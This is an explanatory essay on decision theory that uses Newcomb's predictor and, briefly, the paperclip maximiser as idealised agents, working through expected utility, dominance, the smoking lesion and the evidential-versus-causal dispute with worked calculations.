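# Idealised agents in decision theory: Newcomb's predictor and the paperclip maximiser as tools for studying instrumental rationality

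## Instrumental rationality and the use of invented agents

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what the agent wants and believes. The agent is usually a person, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) applies the word to any entity capable of deliberation and action. Philosophers also use idealised agents, which are invented agents with a property that no real agent has in full. Two famous examples are Newcomb's predictor, which forecasts a person's choice before the person makes it, and the paperclip maximiser, which wants nothing but paperclips. Philosophers ask what it would be rational to do when faced with such an agent, or as one. This helps them study instrumental rationality, which is skill in choosing means to one's ends, whatever those ends are worth.

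### Means and ends

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone displays instrumental rationality insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. A traveller fails by this standard if she intends to catch the early train and knows she will oversleep without an alarm, but doesn't set one. The standard doesn't assess whether the train was worth catching.

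David Hume gave the classic argument for refusing to judge ends in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He held that a man breaks no rule of reason if he would sooner see "the destruction of the whole world" than have his finger scratched, or if he chooses his own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness. He argued that reason discovers truth and falsehood. A belief can be true or false because it represents the world, but a passion such as anger represents nothing, so it cannot conflict with the facts. Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when a mistake about causes and effects leads a person to choose useless means. In both cases, he insisted, the judgement is at fault, not the passion. For example, a man may long for a fruit because he believes it is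 delicious, and lose the longing when a friend corrects him.

Many philosophers doubt that this makes Hume a theorist of instrumental rationality. If every fault lies in a belief, no choice is ever irrational in itself, including a choice to ignore the only means that would work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality illustrates the problem with a case from the philosopher John Broome. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that the open window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, yet he is plainly irrational. By contrast, a driver who wants to reach Memphis and stays on the wrong road, convinced that it leads there, has a false belief but makes a sensible choice given that belief. The modern notion therefore concerns the fit between a person's ends, beliefs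 and choices, and it takes from Hume's remark the idea that the ends themselves are not open to assessment.

Some philosophers study this fit as coherence among a person's beliefs and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today and believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, but does not intend to get on it. Each attitude may be reasonable on its own, but the combination is incoherent. Two observers can agree on this while disagreeing about whether the end is worth pursuing. Immanuel Kant's doctor and poisoner are incoherent in the same way if they intend to cure or to kill but do not intend to take the step they believe necessary. It does not follow that the poisoner ought to poison. On one widely discussed view, set out in Wallace and Kiesewetter's *Practical Reason* (2024),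 the requirement is to take the means or give up the end, so the poisoner can satisfy it by giving up the end.

Whether a person is instrumentally rational is a separate question from what he has reason to do. Suppose a madman wants above all to start a nuclear war, and knows that pressing a certain button will start one. He acts coherently if he presses it. Philosophers who derive reasons from desires have to say that he ought to press it, while those who derive reasons from what is valuable independently of anyone's desires can say that he ought not to. Some philosophers hold that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality, in which case the wickedness of an end could never by itself make pursuing it irrational. But one can assess how well the madman chooses his means without settling these disputes.

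### Choice under uncertainty

The bike and the hotel window are easy cases because each involves one end and one means. Real people have many ends and seldom know which means will work. Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that someone who wants both leisure and professional success may have to give up leisure if success matters more to them, so the sensible course is the one that best advances the whole set of ends. Decision theorists express this idea mathematically using three notions.

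The basic concept is preference. An agent prefers one option to another when she considers it more desirable or more choice-worthy. Theorists usually require that preferences be complete, so that the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. A common defence of transitivity is that someone who violates it may accept a series of trades, each of which looks acceptable to her, and end up with what she started with, minus some money. Utility is a number that measures preference, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Credence is degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1.

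In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6.

| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The rows are acts, the columns are states of the world outside her control, and the cells are outcomes with their utilities. The expected utility of an act is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability given the act:

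EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

The expected utility of taking the umbrella is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and that of leaving it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Expected utility theory is the view that a rational agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, so the walker should take the umbrella. If her credence in rain fell below one half, she should leave it.

The utilities must represent more than a ranking. If 5, 0 and 10 are replaced with 4, 2 and 8, the walker still ranks being dry and free first and being wet last, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, at 4.4 against 4. The two sets of numbers describe people with different attitudes to gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory explains how to measure utilities using a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between a sure trip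 to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. By the same method, the original walker places "dry but encumbered" halfway between her worst outcome and her best, while the second walker places it only a third of the way up, which means she minds getting wet less, compared with the nuisance of carrying an umbrella.

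Utility in this sense need not be pleasure, money or self-interest. If a person prefers giving to charity over lavish dinners, her utilities will reflect that. Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that theorists often read expected utility theory as an account of taking the appropriate means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be". The theory rules out certain combinations of preferences but does not limit their content. A philosopher can therefore write down a utility function that counts only paperclips and still ask what an agent with that function should do.

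A choice can also be rational and turn out badly, or irrational and turn out well. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, takes an example from a textbook by Martin Peterson. In 1700 King Carl of Sweden and his 8,000 troops attacked a Russian army about ten times as large, and won because an unexpected blizzard blinded the Russians. Carl's decision was right, in the sense that no alternative would have turned out better, but it was not rational, because he had no good grounds for expecting to win.

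Expected utility theory has rivals, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. The entry lists four challenges to the theory, none of which affects the umbrella example: infinite values, goods that can't readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

### The dominance principle

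Sometimes an agent can rank two acts without any probabilities. In another example that Muehlhauser and crazy88 take from Peterson, Jane is at a new restaurant and has no idea how good the chef is. Monkfish will be superb from a good chef and terrible from a bad one. With either chef, a hamburger will be edible, and she will go hungry if she orders no main course. Jane cannot yet decide between the monkfish and the hamburger, but she can rule out ordering no main course, since the hamburger is better whoever is cooking.

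One act strongly dominates another if it has a better outcome in every state. It weakly dominates the other if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. According to the dominance principle, an act that dominates another is the more rational of the two.

The dominance principle is uncontroversial only when the states are independent of the act. A person deciding whether to steal a coat might divide the future into two states, one in which the police charge her with theft and one in which they do not. If they charge her, she would rather be in jail with a coat than without one, and if they do not, she would rather be free with a coat than without one. Theft is better in both states, so it dominates. This reasoning is absurd because stealing the coat makes the charge more likely.

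"Independent" here can mean either that the act has no influence on the state or that learning of the act provides no evidence about the state. In the coat case both kinds of independence fail, since theft causes the charge and is also evidence that one is coming. In the umbrella case both hold, at least by the walker's own credences. Newcomb's problem is famous largely because people have to say which kind matters to solve it, which is rarely necessary in everyday examples.

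### Abstraction and idealisation

The umbrella table omits much about a person leaving the house, and some of what it includes is false. *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking* (Sánchez-Dorado, 2025) explains that philosophers of science commonly distinguish these two departures from the truth. Abstraction means omitting a feature, and idealisation means deliberately introducing a falsehood, as when economists assume perfectly rational subjects or physicists assume frictionless planes. The table abstracts by omitting the colour of the umbrella. It idealises by giving the walker a degree of belief in rain of exactly 0.6, since few people have beliefs that precise.

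Sánchez-Dorado argues, mainly from a set of maps, that the line between omitting and inventing is hard to hold in practice. In the 1950s the oceanographer Marie Tharp drew the floor of the Atlantic without its water. Leaving out the water obliged her to invent details, such as shadows on mountains that no sunlight reaches. Something similar happens in decision theory. A theorist who leaves out the time and effort of deliberation also assumes, in effect, that deliberation takes neither, which is false of every human being. The assumption is harmless in the umbrella example, but for a chess player with two minutes left on the clock, it could change which move is worth looking for.

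Theorists make assumptions they know to be false so that they can study one factor while holding others fixed. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, compares models of rational choice with Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume on the assumption that temperature stays constant. Temperatures do vary, but holding temperature fixed lets a physicist see the effect of a change in volume alone. Philosophers hold factors fixed in invented cases by stipulation, which means stating facts about the case that the reader has to take as given, however unlikely they would be in life.

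### Where an idealisation can sit

An invented case can depart from reality in the agent whose choice is being assessed, in that agent's surroundings, or in the agent's ends. Weirich observes that models of rational choice typically idealise agents and their decision problems, which covers the first two. Ends should be treated separately because a theory of instrumental rationality takes them as given, so whoever invents a case can give the agent any ends.

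Decision theorists usually idealise the decider as a flawless reasoner. Muehlhauser and crazy88 describe the normative branch of decision theory as the study of what an ideal agent, with perfect rationality and infinite computing power, would choose. Human beings fall far short of this ideal. They cannot check all their beliefs for consistency, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, some epistemologists have concluded that complete consistency is the wrong standard for people. The idealisation is still useful because it rules out faulty reasoning as an explanation. If an ideal decider does badly in some case, we have reason to suspect the principle she followed or the case itself.

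An idealisation of the surroundings leaves the decider as she is but puts her in an extraordinary situation, such as facing a being that knows what she will do. Game theorists often idealise both the decider and her surroundings. In what Weirich calls an ideal game, every player is rational, prescient and informed about the game, so each player's surroundings include the foresight of the others. Such foresight can link a decider's act to the state of the world more closely than in ordinary life, which lets philosophers test principles, such as dominance, that everyday cases do not test.

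Human ends are numerous and often vague. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that people want successful careers and want to be loyal to their friends without being clear what either requires. Some comparisons between ends may also have no answer. It is doubtful that a rational agent must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. An agent with one countable goal can compare any two known outcomes by counting. Since it has no other goal that could conflict with this one, only its choice of means is left to examine.

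Newcomb's predictor is an idealised part of the decider's environment. It forecasts whether the decider will take only a closed box or also an open box containing $1,000, and it puts $1 million in the closed box only if it predicts that the decider will leave the open one. The decider chooses after the predictor has either put the million in the closed box or left it out.

The paperclip maximiser is an agent with idealised ends. Its only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible, and it values everything else, including its own survival, only as a means to that goal.

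## Newcomb's problem and the stipulations around the predictor

William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960 but never published it. Wolpert and Benford's *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010) reports that he invented it to test his own ideas. Benford, who wrote several papers with him, recalls that Newcomb would have taken only the closed box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about the problem at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, the Princeton scientist Martin Kruskal. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), Nozick called it the most consequential party he had ever attended. He wrote about the problem in his doctoral dissertation and then in a 1969 essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, which made it famous among philosophers.

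In the usual version, the box with the $1,000 is transparent and the one that may hold the million is opaque. Philosophers call taking only the opaque box one-boxing, and taking both boxes two-boxing. The decider knows the predictor's rule for filling the opaque box, but not the prediction. Both boxes were closed in Nozick's original, but Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that a transparent box makes the case easier to explain without changing its structure.

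| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | nothing |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two main arguments in 1974, when he replied to readers' letters in Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. The first argument is that the decider should take only the opaque box, because she will then almost certainly find the million in it, whereas if she takes both boxes, the predictor will almost certainly have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The second is that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, so she should take both. The million is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in either case.

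### The evidential calculation

The argument for one box is an application of evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on doing it. Let R be the predictor's accuracy, meaning the probability that the forecast is right given the act the decider actually chooses. Let M be the million and K the thousand, and suppose for now that utility is proportional to money. The value of each act according to EDT is then:

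V(one box) = R × M

V(both boxes) = (1 − R) × (M + K) + R × K = (1 − R) × M + K

If the predictor is right nine times in ten, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

The predictor need not be nearly that good. One-boxing has the higher value when R × M > (1 − R) × M + K. Moving the terms in M to the left gives (2R − 1) × M > K, and therefore:

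R > 1/2 + K/2M

With these prizes the threshold is 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, extends this result to predictors that are better at foreseeing one choice than the other. In that case, only the average of the two accuracies has to exceed the threshold. The threshold would rise to 0.55 if the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one.

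Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right with probability 0.6. EDT still recommends taking one box at that accuracy, because the expected payoff is $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both. The statistician Radford Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026), he notes that philosophers now often discuss the problem with a predictor that is right only 90 per cent of the time.

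"Right 90 per cent of the time" is ambiguous, though, because a predictor may be less accurate about one-boxers than about two-boxers. When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first met the problem, he supposed that nearly everyone would take both boxes, in which case a predictor could forecast two-boxing every time and be about 90 per cent accurate. If 90 people in every 100 did take both, this predictor would be wrong about every one-boxer. The opaque box would always be empty, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes for the $1,000. Neal therefore requires the same accuracy for people who take one box as for people who take two. The distinction also matters when judging a predictor's record. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry in an online reference work, supposes that the predictor has run 67 earlier trials without a mistake. By EDT's standards, this is strong evidence for one-boxing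 only if a fair number of those 67 people took one box and found the million.

### The causal calculation

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Since the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, the choice has no effect on its contents. Let q be the decider's credence that the million is in the box. She may have no idea what q should be, but whatever it is, she uses the same q to assess both acts:

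U(one box) = q × M

U(both boxes) = q × (M + K) + (1 − q) × K = q × M + K

Under CDT, two-boxing is always worth K more than one-boxing. If q is 0.2, two-boxing is worth $201,000 and one-boxing $200,000. If q is 0.95, they are worth $951,000 and $950,000. The calculation does not use R, so CDT recommends two-boxing however accurate the predictor is.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because she believes that the contents of the opaque box are already fixed, so leaving the other box behind would cost her $1,000. She expects the predictor to have foreseen this choice, and so expects to leave with only $1,000. Several of Gardner's correspondents thought this reasoning was an attempt to outwit the predictor, and Nozick corrected them.

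CDT took shape as an answer to Nozick's essay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces it to a letter that Stalnaker wrote to Lewis in 1972. Stalnaker proposed weighting each outcome by the probability of a conditional, such as "if I were to take one box, the forecast would have been one-boxing". Because the act doesn't influence the forecast, this conditional has the same probability as a forecast of one-boxing. In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a developed version of the proposal. They used *value*, V, for how good it would be to learn that one had done an act, and *utility*, U, for how effective the act is at bringing about what one wants.

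### Evidence without influence

V and U agree in the earlier examples of the coat and the umbrella because an act is evidence about a state only if it also influences that state. They differ in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is in the box but does not cause it to be there.

Many of Gardner's correspondents thought they could dissolve the conflict by dividing the possibilities differently. Instead of asking what the forecast was, they asked whether it was right:

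| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table, and the probability of each column is the same whichever act the decider chooses, which is not true of the original table. They concluded that only the second table gives a fair picture and that the argument from dominance fails. But although the decider can't influence what the forecast was, she can influence whether it was right. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, she can make the forecast wrong by taking both boxes. Each table therefore meets one standard of independence, causal or probabilistic, and violates the other, so neither can show which standard matters.

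Nozick had considered the correspondents' rule in 1969 and rejected it, using the example of a man who knows that his father was either S, who carried a gene for a fatal disease, or T, who did not. The gene also produces a tendency toward the scholarly life. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player, whether or not he has the gene. If he reasons as an evidential decision theorist, he may choose baseball, because choosing the academic life would be evidence that S was his father and that he will die young. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. He concluded that dominance fails only when an act influences the state, not when it is merely evidence for the state. He added that whatever makes Newcomb's problem harder than the disease case might also be a reason to answer it differently, so anyone who relies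 on the comparison has to explain why Newcomb's problem is less clear.

Wolpert and Benford argue that Newcomb's problem is not a single problem. The one-boxer treats the predictor's accuracy as fixed and takes herself to control how likely she is to one-box. The two-boxer treats the forecast as fixed and takes herself to be free to choose independently of it. They prove that these assumptions are incompatible for almost any accuracy above one half. If the forecast tracks her choice better than chance, and she might choose either option, then her choice is not statistically independent of the forecast. They infer that people who give different answers are playing different games. Neal replies that the two-boxer's game, as they define it, leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. This seems right, because a forecast can be correlated with a choice that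 has no influence on it, and the two-boxer's argument requires only that there is no such influence. The causal calculation above allows the choice to carry information about the box, but assumes that this information is not a reason for choosing.

### The smoking lesion

An act can be evidence for something it doesn't cause even without a predictor. In the smoking lesion problem, a genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The philosopher Reuben Stern calls his version "Big Tobacco's Dream", after the industry's hope that a gene would explain the whole correlation between smoking and lung cancer.

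Suppose that 50 people in a population of 100 have the lesion, and that 40 of them smoke, as do 10 of the 50 people without it. Everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. Then 80 per cent of smokers get cancer, compared with 20 per cent of non-smokers. Suppose also that a person in this population values avoiding cancer at 1,000 and the pleasure of smoking at 1. If she applies EDT using these frequencies, abstaining is worth 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 and smoking is worth 0.2 × 1,000 + 1 = 201. If she applies CDT, she takes her chance of having the lesion to be one half whether or not she smokes, so abstaining is worth 500 and smoking is worth 501.

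Statisticians call this pattern confounding. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws it as a diagram with arrows from the lesion to both smoking and cancer. In his notation, EDT compares E(U|A = a), the average utility of the people who choose act a, while CDT compares E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made everyone do a. In the population above, 50 people would get cancer whether everyone were made to smoke or everyone were made to stop. Sjölander regards the smoking lesion as relatively uncontroversial and Newcomb's problem as far more controversial, although both have the same payoff table.

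Newcomb's problem, like the smoking lesion, involves a common cause. The decider's earlier state of mind leads to both the forecast and her later choice. The two cases differ in how much of her thinking the correlation covers. The predictor forecasts the choice itself, including the effect of any argument she thinks of while deciding. The lesion works by giving people a craving for tobacco, which a person can notice before she decides whether to smoke. Once she notices it, she already has evidence that she has the lesion. If the lesion affects smoking only through the craving, then giving in to it is no further evidence, and EDT and CDT both imply that she may as well smoke.

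The two theories stay in conflict only if the example is changed to close this gap. A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does this by stipulating that the lesion also weakens resistance to the craving and encourages people to rationalise. Deciding to smoke is then further evidence of the lesion, even to someone who already knows all of the smoker's preferences. The commenter thought the smoker should abstain in this version. Another replied that she should still smoke, because in the example choosing to smoke does not cause cancer. This version is about as contentious as Newcomb's problem.

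CDT and the simple form of EDT each treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion alike. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) discuss the two problems together to motivate functional decision theory (FDT), which treats them differently. According to FDT, an agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Newcomb's predictor bases its forecast on the procedure, so FDT recommends one-boxing. The smoking lesion involves no such prediction, so FDT recommends smoking.

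### Stipulations as experimental controls

The predictor separates evidence from influence only if nothing else in the story gives the decider a reason to prefer one act. Later writers have therefore added stipulations. Forum writers usually call the predictor Omega and picture it as an alien with a fixed set of habits. Arbital's entry specifies several of these habits, and Neal sets out thirteen conditions of his own. The table pairs some common stipulations with the considerations they remove.

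| Stipulation | Consideration it removes |
|---|---|
| The predictor meets each decider only once | Earning a reputation as a one-boxer |
| It earns the prize money by selling electricity | Concern for whoever would otherwise be paying |
| The transparent box burns up if left behind | Leaving $1,000 for somebody else |
| Its notes describing the setup are always true | Suspicion of a trick |
| It uses ordinary computation and no time travel | The choice causing the earlier forecast |
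| It exerts no control over the decider's mind | The forecast causing the choice |
| Its models of people have no experiences | The thought that one might be such a model |
| It leaves before the decider chooses | Pleasing it or bargaining with it |
| Utility is proportional to money | Differences in how people value a large sum |

Several of these stipulations protect the premise that the choice can't affect the opaque box, and the causal argument is very sensitive to that premise. Suppose the decider has credence t that the setup is a trick, and that an accomplice will fill the opaque box after she chooses, to match her choice. By CDT's own method, one-boxing is then worth t × M + (1 − t) × q × M, and two-boxing is worth (1 − t) × q × M + K. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever t × M > K, so with the usual prizes a causal decision theorist should take one box if t is above 0.001. The same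 calculation applies if she suspects that her choice affects the earlier forecast. Schmidtz and Wright reach a similar verdict without the arithmetic. They would take both boxes if they knew that their choice had no causal bearing on the contents, and would have reason to take only the opaque box if they couldn't rule out such an effect.

The predictor must be honest, and the decider must be almost completely sure of it. Neal therefore requires the decider's evidence about the setup to be so strong that, while deliberating, she ignores the possibility of being mistaken. People are rarely that sure of anything a stranger tells them about money, and some of the attraction of one-boxing may come from doubts they are supposed to set aside.

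A second meeting with the predictor would have a similar effect. If the predictor studies past behaviour, one-boxing today could make it more likely to forecast one-boxing tomorrow. If this raises the chance of tomorrow's million by more than 0.1 percentage points, the expected gain exceeds the $1,000 given up today, and one-boxing would be rational under CDT. Neal rules out any motive to influence future predictions, and remarks that this probably means nobody can take part twice.

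Neal also gives the decider ample time to think, with paper and pencil, after the predictor has filled the boxes. Thinking done beforehand might influence the forecast. Some of Gardner's correspondents saw this and said they would try to settle on one box if the predictor was still observing them, but would take both if it had made its forecast before they first heard of the problem. Lewis thinks the order of events adds drama but isn't essential. In his view, the prediction could be made at the same time as the choice or even later, provided that nothing the decider does can affect it.

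The ban on mind control prevents the predictor from filling the box and then steering the decider toward the matching choice. A predictor that did this would always be right, but there would be no deliberation left to assess. Neal therefore allows the predictor's examination to bore people, but not to alter their thinking in any less ordinary way. He also requires deciders to be free, in the everyday sense, to reconsider and reach a new conclusion.

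### Money as the only motive

Other stipulations make money the only thing at stake. A considerate decider might not take all she could get if the prize came from somebody's pocket, so the money comes from electricity sales. She might also leave the transparent box for the next person if it stayed on the table, so the box destroys itself if she leaves it. Neal gets the same result by describing the decider instead of the predictor. His decider cares how much she receives in this one episode, and does not care about other deciders or the predictor's wealth.

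People look for a third option no matter what the stipulations are. Five of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* proposed some form of cheating, such as scanning the boxes first. Another reader suggested selling the contents of whatever he was about to take to a bystander for $10,000 before choosing. These schemes would be sensible in life, but they don't address the thought experiment, because the question is which of two acts is better when there are only two.

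The assumption that utility is proportional to money matters less than the others. The political scientist William Riker suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers merely value money differently. Nozick answered that people can disagree about Newcomb's problem and still make the same choices among ordinary gambles, which reveal how much someone values an extra dollar. Dropping the assumption also barely changes the threshold. Take a decider with $10,000 in savings whose utility is the logarithm of her total wealth, so that each doubling of it is worth the same to her. For her, EDT recommends one box whenever R exceeds about 0.505, instead of 0.5005. The causal calculation changes a little more, because the extra $1,000 is worth nearly a hundred times as much to her if the opaque box is empty as it is if the box is full. The advantage of two-boxing is therefore no longer constant, but it is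 still positive in both cases, which is all that the dominance argument requires. Neal calls the assumption a convenience, since one could always adjust the prizes to restore the proportions.

### What the decider may know about herself

The condition to which Neal gives most attention concerns the decider's knowledge. EDT tells her to use her own probabilities, which depend on everything she knows, whereas R is a fact about deciders in general. The calculation of $900,000 against $101,000 is correct for her only if she has no reason to think the predictor more or less reliable in her own case. Writing C for "the forecast is correct", A₁ and A₂ for taking one box and taking both, and B for everything she knows, Neal requires that:

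Pr(C, given A₁ and B) = Pr(C, given A₂ and B) = R

B can include the facts that she lives in Paris, has a headache, hated her course on decision theory, or is currently inclined to take one box. Once she takes her choice into account, her estimate of the predictor's accuracy must not depend on any of these facts. In realistic versions of the problem, Neal accepts probabilities very close to R, rather than exactly R.

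This condition is easier to accept when the predictor is very accurate. If the predictor is wrong about one person in ten, the decider may suspect that something unusual about her makes her one of the exceptions. That is much harder to believe if the predictor is wrong about only one person in ten thousand.

Neal shows how easily a story can violate the condition by examining a game-show scene that Viger, Hefer and Viger published in 2019. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time, has interviewed two contestants. The first, a single working parent of three, says that she needs the money and that most people who take one box win the million, so she takes one box and wins it. The second, a graduate student in philosophy, tells the host that Cassandra asked her only whether she was one. She reasons that the contents of the boxes are already settled, takes both and goes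 home with $1,000, muttering that otherwise she would have had nothing.

The student in this scene can work out the forecast before she chooses. Her classmates have just scoffed at the first contestant for taking one box, so she knows what philosophy students think of the problem, and she knows that Cassandra had no other basis for the forecast. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that the opaque box is empty. Her choice gives her no reason to change that figure. The chance that Cassandra was right is therefore 0.99 if the student takes both boxes and 0.01 if she takes only the opaque box, whereas Neal's condition requires the two chances to be equal. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 to her, and taking both is worth $11,000. The two theories agree that she should take both, so although the scene appears to make fun of two-boxers, her small winnings are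 no evidence for either theory against the other.

Neal tries to repair the scene by making the student a newcomer to philosophy who used to be a military intelligence officer and hasn't heard what her classmates think. If she considers herself a typical student of philosophy, her own choice is now evidence of what most such students do, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But if she thinks her unusual career sets her apart, the condition fails again, because Cassandra could be right about 99 per cent of philosophy students while having no skill at predicting former intelligence officers.

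The same condition rules out assuming that every decider is perfectly rational, an idealisation that decision theorists usually welcome. Perfectly rational deciders would all choose alike, so the predictor's task would be trivial, and anyone who worked out the rational choice would know what was in the box. Neal's population therefore has to include both people who take one box and people who take two. It must not exclude those who think carefully, since a long academic inquiry into what to do has little point for people who won't think about their choice. The question is still what a rational decider should do, even though not everyone in the population is perfectly rational.

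### Choosing at random

A decider who can't make up her mind might toss a coin, which creates a difficulty for every version of the problem. Suppose the predictor knows each decider's odds but can't foresee the toss, and forecasts whichever act is more likely. Someone known to take one box with probability 0.51 would always find the million and collect the extra $1,000 49% of the time. Her expected winnings would be $1,000,490, more than anyone could expect from simply taking one box.

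Nozick dealt with randomised choices by penalising them. In his version, if the predictor foresees that the decider will base her choice on a random event, it leaves the opaque box empty. With a reliable predictor, someone who tosses a fair coin can then expect about $500, since she gets nothing when she takes one box and $1,000 when she takes both. This removes the temptation to randomise, but Neal finds the rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose reasoning involves logarithms. The rule also changes what the payoffs depend on, since two people who both take only the opaque box can receive different amounts because they reached that choice differently. Arbital's entry objects to Nozick's rule on this ground, calling it a violation of "algorithm-independence", and supposes instead that Omega can predict coin tosses. Choosing by coin toss is then as predictable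 as any other choice, so the original payoffs stand. Leslie (1991) describes a similar case, in which the decider has faced the boxes twenty thousand times and often chosen as randomly as possible, but the predictor has foreseen every choice. This solution requires a more extraordinary predictor, which has to foresee how a coin will land as well as what a person will think.

Neal asks what happens to the problem if the coin is left unpredictable. Suppose that half of all deciders take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second. It correctly predicts 80 per cent of one-boxers and 80 per cent of two-boxers, so R is 0.8 and the problem appears sound to an outside observer. But a decider who has settled on a 0.8 chance of one-boxing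 can infer that the million is in the box. The forecast is then certain to be right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both. By knowing her own plan, she has broken the same condition that Cassandra's student broke, and EDT would now recommend ignoring the coin and taking both boxes.

A weaker condition can still be met, since before she tosses, the decider's overall probability of a correct forecast is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which equals R. Neal uses this version to discuss cases in which randomising might be advantageous. He also describes a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which a predictor that foresees a probability p of one-boxing puts the million in the box with the same probability p. EDT then recommends setting p at 1 and CDT recommends setting it at 0, so they still disagree. However, the forecast becomes less accurate, and for someone who tosses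 a fair coin it is right only half the time.

Neal thinks one can largely ignore randomising in the ordinary problem, because the usual arguments favour one act outright and give the decider no reason to randomise. It is also not always clear what counts as random. A decider might resolve to take one box if the digits of her phone number have an even sum. She is unlikely to know the answer until she adds them up, so to her the method is as random as a coin toss, but a predictor that knew her number and her plan could work out the result first.

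## How a predictor could predict, and whether a perfect one is coherent

The accuracy R measures how often a predictor is right, not how it makes its forecasts. The predictor might use statistics about people like the decider, test her for a gene, judge her character in an interview, or simulate her thinking in detail. The method can change which choice is rational. EDT's advice depends on what evidence the decider's choice gives her about the forecast, so it may change once she knows what the predictor based its forecast on. CDT's advice changes only if the method lets her choice affect what is in the opaque box.

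Stern suggests that the dispute between EDT and CDT is really about the nature of choice. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of a 2018 essay collection, Gallow replies that predictability isn't what divides the two sides. If the decider can choose in a way the predictor can't foresee, EDT recommends that she use it to take both boxes. But CDT recommends taking both whether or not she is predictable.

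### Statistics about groups

Neal argues that a moderately accurate predictor needs no unusual powers. Most habits and tastes differ on average between groups of people, and it would be a coincidence if the tendency to take one box did not. His predictor sorts people into categories, one of which might be people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. A trait can help predict the choice even if, like height, it probably has little influence on it.

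The predictor could forecast that each person will do what most people in their category do, but it would then usually be better at foreseeing one choice than the other. Suppose that 80 per cent of the population belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and the remaining 20 per cent to a category in which 55 per cent do. The predictor would then be right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. To equalise these rates, it can forecast one-boxing for a random 14 per cent of the larger category, which makes it right about 77 per cent of both groups. That is far above the 50.05 per cent at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box.

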